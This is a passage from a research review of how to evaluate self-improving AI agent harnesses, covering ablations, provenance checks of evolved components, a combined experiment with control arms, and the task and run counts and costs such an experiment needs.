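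The explanation is plausible, but the data are too noisy to support it. The scores of the four partial harnesses are all consistent with a single attempt per task. With a standard deviation of 3 points per run, even memory's gain of 5.6 points is only about 1.5 standard errors. The sum of 11.1 points also leaves out the loss from the system prompt. With that loss included, the four changes add up to about 9 points. This is less than 2 points above 7.3, and the error on that difference is about 9 points.

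Memory and the system prompt are both text that the model reads, so this is not a contrast between code and text either. The evolved memory holds 12 lessons about particular situations, such as how to cancel queued jobs, while the evolved prompt has 79 lines of general rules. The ablation used the same tasks that had guided the edits, so some lessons may help only because they store fixes for those tasks. Running the knockouts on held-out tasks would test this.

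Lin and colleagues did not publish any deletions from the final harness. The six scores in the table are too few to calculate a Shapley value, because four components have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. With two attempts per task, testing the ten missing combinations would take 1,780 attempts, as many as the whole ten-round search. All seven component types would have 128 combinations. Experimenters can reduce the number by randomly sampling the orders in which components are added, but they also need repeated runs because scores vary. If the standard deviation is 3 points per run, measuring the effect of one deletion with a standard error of 1 point takes 18 runs with the component and 18 without it.

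Some loops already record part of this information. *Self-Harness* scores each proposed edit on top of the current harness, so its logs contain each edit's gain, but only for the order in which the edits were discovered. The recorded gains of the edits it kept will be too high on average, because the loop selected them for scoring well.

### One rule in three places

The C++ harness that Claude Haiku 4.5 evolved for itself in the eight-language experiments has overlapping parts. In the text that Yang and colleagues published, the system prompt includes an instruction to run the failing test before submitting, and a lesson in memory repeats it. A hook then checks the last six messages. If the solver seems about to submit and the messages show no sign of a test, the hook adds a reminder with commands for building the project and running the test.

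Deleting only one of these three copies of the rule may change nothing. If the solver follows the prompt, the hook never has to act, and if the prompt loses the rule, the hook and the memory still supply it. Experimenters who delete each copy separately could therefore conclude that testing before submission is worthless. To measure the rule's effect, they would have to delete all three copies together. They could then restore one copy at a time to see which form works best.

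A little evidence suggests that the hook helps, because the score on the learning tasks rose by 10 points when the loop introduced it. However, that rise is consistent with four more successes in 40 attempts, and the same tasks were also used to decide whether to keep the edit.

A knockout should therefore remove an idea, which may not correspond to a single file. The opposite problem arises in AHE, whose shell tool grew to 1,364 lines. Removing that file would remove the guard against deleting finished work along with every other change to the tool.

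*Self-Harness* likely includes an example of parts that depend on each other. With GLM-5 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 44.4% to 85.0%. The final harness added a rule to fetch every page of records before changing anything and another to give a text answer only when the task asks for information. In one payment task, the agent with the original harness read only the first page and also gave an unnecessary answer. If either mistake is enough to fail the task, neither rule would help here without the other.

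This case would take unusually little extra testing to settle. Zhang and colleagues already have scores for the harness with neither rule and with both, so only the two harnesses with one rule each still need to be tested. Running both with two attempts at each of the 180 tasks would take 720 attempts.

### Removing part of the human-designed procedure

Many papers use "ablation" for a different experiment, in which researchers remove a step of the improvement procedure and rerun the whole search. Examples include the DGM's run without an archive and the removal of the auditor in *MetaShare*.

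*ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that trains a model's weights for a chosen task. Its Error Attribution module looks for the causes of failures, Update Direction compares possible remedies, and Executable Model Updates prepares the data and trains the model. People designed all three modules. If the search reached a lower score without Error Attribution, that would show that this human-designed module helps the search, but not which of the system's changes to itself had raised the score.

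Removing a discovered component is the only way to show whether the finished agent depends on it. This usually takes less compute than removing a step from the search process, since it needs new evaluations but no new search. The two experiments can give opposite results for the same system. For example, a diagnosis step may be essential for finding a good edit but useless once the edit is in the harness.

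AHE also has human-designed steps, including the transcript reports and the recorded predictions. Lin and colleagues credit these steps with making the search reliable, but their ablation removes none of them. Xu, whose same-model loop omits most such steps, also did not test the design choices separately.

### Where the ideas came from

A knockout gives the same result whether the editor invented a component, copied it from a website or filled in a blank that people had left. To look for a component's origin, a provenance check compares it with the seed, the prompts and documents the editor received, and known human-built harnesses.

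One edit that *Self-Harness* kept with MiniMax M2.5 shows why the seed matters. The edit interrupts the agent after 50 tool messages and tells it to stop repeating a failed approach. The people who wrote the seed had already thought of this limit and included a setting for it, but the setting was empty and switched off. The loop switched it on, chose the number and wrote the message.

Qwen3.5's loop kept a rule against repeating a failed command with the same parameters. The seed already included the instruction "do not blindly retry the same action", so the edit made existing advice more specific. Another MiniMax edit added an instruction to create a first version of the required output as early as possible, and nothing in the seed resembles it.

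The table applies the check to examples from three systems.

| Component | Closest human source | What the loop added |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-Harness*: interruption after 50 tool messages | An empty setting in the seed | The number and the message |
| *Self-Harness*: no identical retries | A general instruction in the seed | A requirement to change the parameters, target or strategy |
| *Self-Harness*: early first version of the output | None in the seed | The whole instruction |
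| AHE: guard on finished files | Advice in the existing prompt | Code that enforces the advice |
| AHE: check before finishing | Research on human-built harnesses | Its own version of the check |
| Xu: shortened command output | Codex and Claude Code, and an input limit stated in the prompt | Its own code and thresholds |

AHE's editor had more outside help than its bare seed suggests. At the start of the run, a separate research agent spends up to an hour reading about leading coding agents and writes a guide for the editor. Humans instructed that agent to look for real system prompts, middleware code and measured gains from each technique, and specifically mentioned loop detection and a checklist before completion. The evolved middleware includes a final check and warnings about repeated errors. The editor was free to discard the guide and may have arrived at these features from the failures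 alone, but they can't count as independent discoveries.

AHE gained less in Wang and colleagues' fixed-budget comparison, which left out this research step. However, the two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the smaller gain to the missing guide.

Comparing an evolved harness only with its seed can mislead readers about where its rules came from. The human-written diagnostic scheme that Yang and colleagues used already recommended the kind of rules found in their evolved harnesses. The absence of these rules from the seed therefore does not establish Yang and colleagues' claim that the rules must come from the agent's runs.

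Xu removed more of these sources. The editor could reach only a few sites, such as software package registries. In the first round, all four models still added code to shorten long command outputs and compress the conversation history. Codex and Claude Code also shorten long outputs.

The shortened output clearly helped one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions not used in the search, the agent with the seed harness crashed on 65 of 100 tasks because the output was too long. With the evolved harness, it answered 57 of those 65 correctly.

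It is less clear whose idea this was. The editor's prompt stated the model's input limit, and the failures showed that the seed kept exceeding it. The models may have worked out the remedy from this information or remembered it from human-built harnesses in their training data. A match with a prompt doesn't prove influence either. Xu's prompt named skills, memory and sub-agents as possible additions, but none of the evolved harnesses contained them.

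Experimenters can test whether a source mattered by withholding it and repeating the search several times. For example, they could delete the empty setting from the *Self-Harness* seed or turn off AHE's research agent. If the component still appears about as often, that source was not necessary. This does not work for training data, which experimenters can't remove from a finished model. Instead, they need tasks whose useful facts did not exist when the model was trained, such as the invented company rules in *GDPevo*.

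## An experiment that combines the controls

Each control, including knockouts, rules out only some of the rival explanations for a gain. Existing studies each used a few controls on different models, benchmarks and loops, so their results are hard to combine. One experiment could run all the controls on the same system. With a cheap current model, the loops and scoring would cost under $10,000, and the engineers for the human comparison would probably cost more than that.

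### Which explanations each study ruled out

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) combines several controls in its study of a coding agent called ELITE. The same model served as both editor and solver, and the editor never saw a benchmark result. In each round, the agent writes seven new versions of itself from the same parent, and the model combines the compatible changes into one successor. Over three complete runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which selected agents by their results on those same tasks, reached 86.7% from the same starting agent.

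Human design might still explain ELITE's gain, although a stronger editor and lucky selection cannot. When the researchers removed the fixed checks confirming that each new version runs and keeps its basic structure, the average fell to 59.4%, erasing the whole gain. None of their seven ablations froze the editor.

The table compares ELITE with the main studies from earlier sections. "None" means that the rival did about as well as the loop, or that the test was too small to rule that out.

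| Study | Controls | Rival explanation it made unlikely | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Darwin Gödel Machine* | Frozen editor, no archive | The original editor would have done as well | o1's diagnoses, unequal cost, luck in single runs |
| Hyperagents | Frozen editor, editors swapped on the same solver | The original editor would have done as well on a new task | Knowledge of one formatting fault |
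| SelfSearch | Frozen editor, no session records, no selection on scores | Lucky selection | A stronger editor, differences of only a few tasks |
| ELITE | Same model, no task feedback, three runs | A stronger editor, lucky selection | Human-designed checks, whether the editor improved |
| Lin and colleagues | Seven editors, six solvers | A stronger editor, for written instructions | Whether the content of the instructions mattered |
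| Eight-language study | Same model, human harness, planted fact | A stronger editor | Human-written failure classes, unmatched human effort |
| Sampling against program evolution | Equal budget, majority vote | None | Harnesses for long software tasks |
| Fixed-budget test of harness evolution | Same model, repeated attempts, new tasks | None on command-line tasks | A gain of up to about 5 points on new tasks |
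| Hu and Tang | Held-out items, larger selection sets | Luck, for sorting questions | Whether the editor needed the failures it saw |
| Prompt optimisation with wrong keys | Wrong answers, no data | None | Moderate effects, the value of the questions themselves |
| He's controlled studies | Same target, different failures | Generic edits, for repairing the target | Gains on other tasks |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | Parts added one at a time | None | Luck, ideas from human-built harnesses |

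Two audits suggest that such gaps are common. Hu and Tang cite L. Arce's 2026 audit of 41 papers, which found that studies commonly omit controls needed for valid conclusions. According to the audit's title, most of the papers fail at least two "evaluation traps". Hu and Tang do not say which controls are missing.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* gives more detail on 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving. It found that 60% tested the final system on tasks not used for selection, 37% included a rival with the same budget, 22% scored at least two complete reruns, and 19% ran a null control such as shuffled feedback. The 60% figure is probably too high, because a language model did most of the work of classifying the studies. In the random sample that people also classified, only 45% tested on tasks not used for selection, and 14% scored reruns.

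### The experiment, arm by arm

The combined experiment uses one model, one simple starting harness, a selection set and a held-out set. Before the first run, the experimenters fix the budget, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing which harness a run returns. Nobody looks at held-out results until the runs have finished.

1. **Full same-model loop.** One model solves the tasks, diagnoses the failures and writes the edits, and the harness cannot call any other model. Each improved harness also becomes the next editor.
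2. **Frozen editor.** The starting harness does all the diagnosis and editing. It may produce fewer working versions, as it did in the DGM, so the experimenters compare the two loops both at equal cost and at an equal number of working versions. Only the first comparison includes the benefit of more reliable editing.
3. **No-op edits.** A script makes changes that do nothing, and the loop selects among them as usual. If 99 useless edits each get one noisy score, *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calculates that a keep-if-better loop will accept about four of them. A list of accepted edits is therefore weak evidence of progress.
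4. **Irrelevant evidence.** The editor reads transcripts and grades of the usual length and format, but from a different agent on a different benchmark. Transcripts of the same agent on other tasks would not do, because they would still reveal general faults in its harness. Selection continues to use the true scores.
5. **Repeated attempts.** The starting harness gets the loop's whole budget, including the tokens that the loop spends on editing. On held-out tasks, it gets only as much computation per task as the evolved harness uses, and neither harness sees the grader's results.
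6. **Expert-built harness.** Engineers improve the same starting harness with comparable resources.
7. **Knockouts.** The experimenters remove ideas from the best harness one at a time, and then in pairs where two parts seem to overlap. They choose the best harness on one half of the held-out tasks and measure the knockouts on the other half, since the winning score is partly luck.

Every loop begins by scoring the same unedited harness, and the spread of these scores shows how much an unchanged agent's score varies. Xu and colleagues got eleven evaluations of one untrained model this way without running any extra ones, because each arm of their study began with that model.

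Experimenters should also check a sample of the failures used as real evidence by hand before the runs start. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* examined 74 tasks from the benchmark Toolathlon, chosen because agents often failed them. It found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, and a well-supported fault in the agent in only 35. Benchmark problems are probably less common in tasks that weren't chosen this way. But if many failures are the grader's fault, real evidence may do no better than irrelevant evidence, even for an editor that learns well.

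### The smallest set of arms for each claim

A team that makes only one of the three claims about self-improvement doesn't need the whole experiment.

| Claim | Smallest set of arms | Result that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship: the solver's own model wrote the helpful edits | Full same-model loop; starting harness with the same computation per task | The evolved harness scores higher on held-out tasks |
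| Compounding: the improved agent writes better edits | Initial and evolved editors, each working from the same harnesses with the same budget | The evolved editor's harnesses score higher on held-out tasks |
| Experience: the edits draw on what happened in the agent's runs | Full loop; loop with irrelevant evidence | Real evidence leads to higher held-out scores |

In all three cases, the result has to hold over repeated runs. The authorship claim does not depend on the no-op arm, because a sealed test set already prevents lucky selection from inflating the result. The no-op arm helps explain why the selection score rose more than the held-out score.

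Testing the compounding claim requires this swap of editors because the two editors in a frozen-editor comparison end up working on different harnesses. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* requires everything except the editor to be identical at the start of the swap, so equal scores alone are not enough. Testing whether gains are speeding up requires several swaps, with editors from different points in the run.

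Both arms that test the experience claim still select edits by their true scores. To measure what those scores contribute, the experimenters would add an arm that accepts edits at random, at the same rate as the full loop.

Experimenters could also vary how informative the evidence is. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the editor one failed attempt, the same agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. In the paper's simulation, the last two kinds of evidence lead to faster improvement with the same budget. But the simulation has a setting for how much better the resulting edits are at fixing faults, so it can't show whether they really are better. If real loops gained more as the evidence became more informative, that would support the experience claim more strongly than a single comparison would.

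The solver may also ignore what the editor has learned, as agents often did with the condensed lessons that Zhao and colleagues tested. If the irrelevant-evidence arm does as well as the full loop, the experimenters should check whether the solver followed the lessons before concluding that the experience was useless.

Some comparisons will be too imprecise to support either answer. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) proposes four verdicts for a claim: supported, unsupported, unresolved and not evaluated. "Unresolved" means that more evidence is needed, not that the claim has weak support. By this standard, SelfSearch's advantage of two to four tasks over its frozen editor is unresolved.

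The other arms compare the loop with practical alternatives. A loop could satisfy all three claims and still use computation less effectively than repeated attempts, or produce a worse harness than an engineer would.

### Two ablations that both find almost nothing

Testing one ingredient at a time can miss a large effect. Suppose the starting harness scores 42 and the experimenters run four versions of the loop, with these invented scores:

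| | Real evidence | Irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving editor | 52 | 51 |
| Frozen editor | 51 | 44 |

Either freezing the editor or replacing the evidence by itself lowers the 10-point gain by 1 point, but doing both lowers it by 8 points. A team that ran only the two separate ablations would conclude that neither factor mattered much and might credit the gain to human design or selection.

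This could happen if each ingredient can do the other's job. An evolved editor might have written a tool for testing its own edits, so it finds faults without being shown any failures. The original editor has no such tool but can make the same repairs when it reads the real failures. The interaction is

52 − 51 − 51 + 44 = −6 points.

In the invented example at the beginning, the separate losses added up to more than the combined loss, but here they add up to much less. Telling the two cases apart requires running the fourth version of the loop, with a frozen editor and irrelevant evidence.

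The fourth version also makes the analysis more demanding, because an interaction combines four noisy scores, while an ordinary comparison uses two. Detecting an interaction therefore takes roughly twice as many tasks as detecting an ordinary difference of the same size.

### What matched human effort means

A fair comparison with experts has to match several resources, but the studies so far have recorded few of them. The DGM paper, for example, compares the DGM with Aider, a coding agent whose developers had tested it on Polyglot for about a year. The DGM's SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Neither figure measures how many hours people spent improving performance.

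For the combined experiment, matched effort would mean the following:

- **Hours:** Engineers record all their working time, including reading and failed ideas. They save the harness at fixed points, such as after 8 and 40 hours, so that readers can see how quickly it improves.
- **Evaluations:** Engineers can run the solver on the selection tasks as many times as the loop can.
- **Money:** Wages and computation together cost no more than the loop.
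- **Access to failures:** Both sides see the same transcripts, grader messages and scores, and neither sees held-out tasks.
- **Prior knowledge:** The engineers have built agents before but have not worked on this benchmark. Both sides have the same documentation and the same access to the web.

Experimenters usually cannot match both hours and money. Ren and colleagues estimate that a DGM run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $45 and took 43 hours. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, $45 buys 27 minutes of work. The original DGM run cost about $22,000, which would buy 220 hours. Experimenters therefore need to match one resource and report the other, or include an expert arm for each.

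The experimenters also have to decide whether the engineers may use AI. Most engineers now would, but an engineer who asks the same model for edits is partly running the self-improvement loop by hand. One group could work without model-written edits and another with its usual tools. Each group needs several engineers, because one unusually good or bad engineer could otherwise decide the result.

The experimenters can't match or count the decades of software engineering that both sides draw on. The model has probably read the code of many public harnesses in training, and an engineer has years of experience that nobody can convert into tokens. The loop also depends on more direct human work, since people wrote its prompts, checks and starting harness, often after pilot runs. The experimenters can record those hours and count them towards the loop's total.

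### How many tasks the comparison needs

Suppose two harnesses attempt the same tasks, and their results differ on a share q of them. If the true difference in success rate is Δ, the variance of the measured difference over n tasks is (q − Δ²)/n. To detect the difference with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the experimenters need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − Δ²) / Δ².

With a difference of 3 points and 15% of tasks changing outcome, this gives

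n = 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,300 tasks.

In that case, only the better harness solves about 117 of the tasks, and only the other solves about 78. The 15% assumption is reasonable for agents of this kind, because two SelfSearch agents disagreed on about 10% of tasks and a typical DGM edit changed about 22%.

The same formula gives the smallest difference that a benchmark of a given size can reliably detect:

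| Paired tasks | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 60 | 13 points |
| 120 | 10 points |
| 500 | 5 points |
| 1,300 | 3 points |

Many of the experiments in earlier sections used fewer than 120 tasks, so most of their small differences were bound to be inconclusive. Xu and colleagues report that a pilot with 112 problems would have led them to conclude wrongly that two training methods did not differ. The combined experiment also makes several comparisons, and if the 5% error rate is split equally among three main ones, each needs about 1,730 tasks.

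SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks. Attempting each one three times reduces the noise from the model's varying answers, but the tasks may still happen to suit one harness, so the result applies mainly to that benchmark. To make a broader claim, the experimenters would have to combine several benchmarks and also report each one separately.

### Why whole runs need repeating

Testing one evolved harness on more tasks makes its score more precise, but doesn't show how much the loop's results vary between runs. In the weight-training experiments by Xu and colleagues, one method lost between 0.55 and 1.53 problems for every problem it gained, depending on the run, so a single run could have suggested either that the method repaired more than it broke or the opposite.

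If the final scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of s, then detecting a difference of Δ between two arms takes about

R = 2 × 7.85 × s² / Δ²

runs per arm. For s = 2 points and Δ = 3 points, this is 7 runs, or about 8 after a correction for small samples. For s = 3, it is 16 before the correction.

The best evidence on s comes from Ren and colleagues, who ran ELITE, the DGM and a related system three times each with DeepSeek. The standard deviation ranged from 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the system and benchmark. But three runs are too few to estimate variation precisely. If the measured standard deviation is 2 points, the true value could be anywhere from about 1 to more than 12.

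The two sources of error also add up. Eight runs per arm and 1,300 tasks would give 80% power only if averaging over the runs removes most of the noise in task results. If the same tasks favour the same arm in every run, power could be close to 50%. The experimenters should use the first few runs to estimate both kinds of variation, without looking at which arm is ahead, and then set the final numbers of runs and tasks.

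### What it would cost, and a cheaper order

Running each of the four loops in the two-by-two table eight times takes 32 runs, which would cost about $1,440 at $45 per run. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, the cost would be $4,000, based on Ren and colleagues' estimate of $125 per DGM run. At the prices the DGM's developers originally paid, the eight full runs and 24 control runs would have cost about $416,000.

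Held-out scoring costs more than the DeepSeek loops. The $45 run included 810 task attempts, so an attempt costs at most 5.6 cents. Scoring 32 evolved harnesses once and the starting harness eight times on 1,300 tasks takes 52,000 attempts, or about $2,900. Swapping two editors between two starting harnesses, with eight runs per combination, adds 32 runs, which cost about $3,800 including scoring. With the first 32 loops included, the total is about $8,100. Three engineers working 40 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $12,000.

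So cost is a much weaker objection to such a study than it was in 2025, at least for cheap models. It still applies to the strongest models, and results from a cheap model may not carry over to them. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, for example, self-editing improved results with GPT-4 but lowered the average score with GPT-3.5.

Running the experiment in stages would reduce the cost for any model, because an early result can make later arms unnecessary.

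1. The experimenters run the full loop three times and compare the final harnesses with the starting harness on held-out tasks, with equal computation per task. With DeepSeek, this costs about $570, including three scorings of the starting harness. If the evolved harnesses are clearly no better, there is no gain to explain, and the study can stop.
2. Next comes the arm that could most directly refute the team's claim. For experience this is the loop with irrelevant evidence, and for compounding it is the swap of editors. Three or four runs are enough to detect a large effect.
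3. If the result is unclear, the experimenters add runs up to the planned number. If freezing the editor and replacing the evidence both seem harmless, they also run the version with both changes before concluding that neither ingredient matters.
4. The expert arm and the knockouts come last. An existing human-built harness can serve as a first test, since it needs no new engineering. If the loop's harness is clearly worse, there is no need to hire engineers to show that people can do better.

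Checking results several times during the study makes a false finding more likely. The experimenters therefore have to set the stopping rules in advance and divide the 5% error rate among the checks, which slightly increases the number of runs needed if the study doesn't stop early.

The early stages are worth running even if a team can't afford the rest. In their study of training model weights, Xu and colleagues spent $27 on an unchanged-model control and $282 on repeated runs, and each control reversed a conclusion they would otherwise have drawn.
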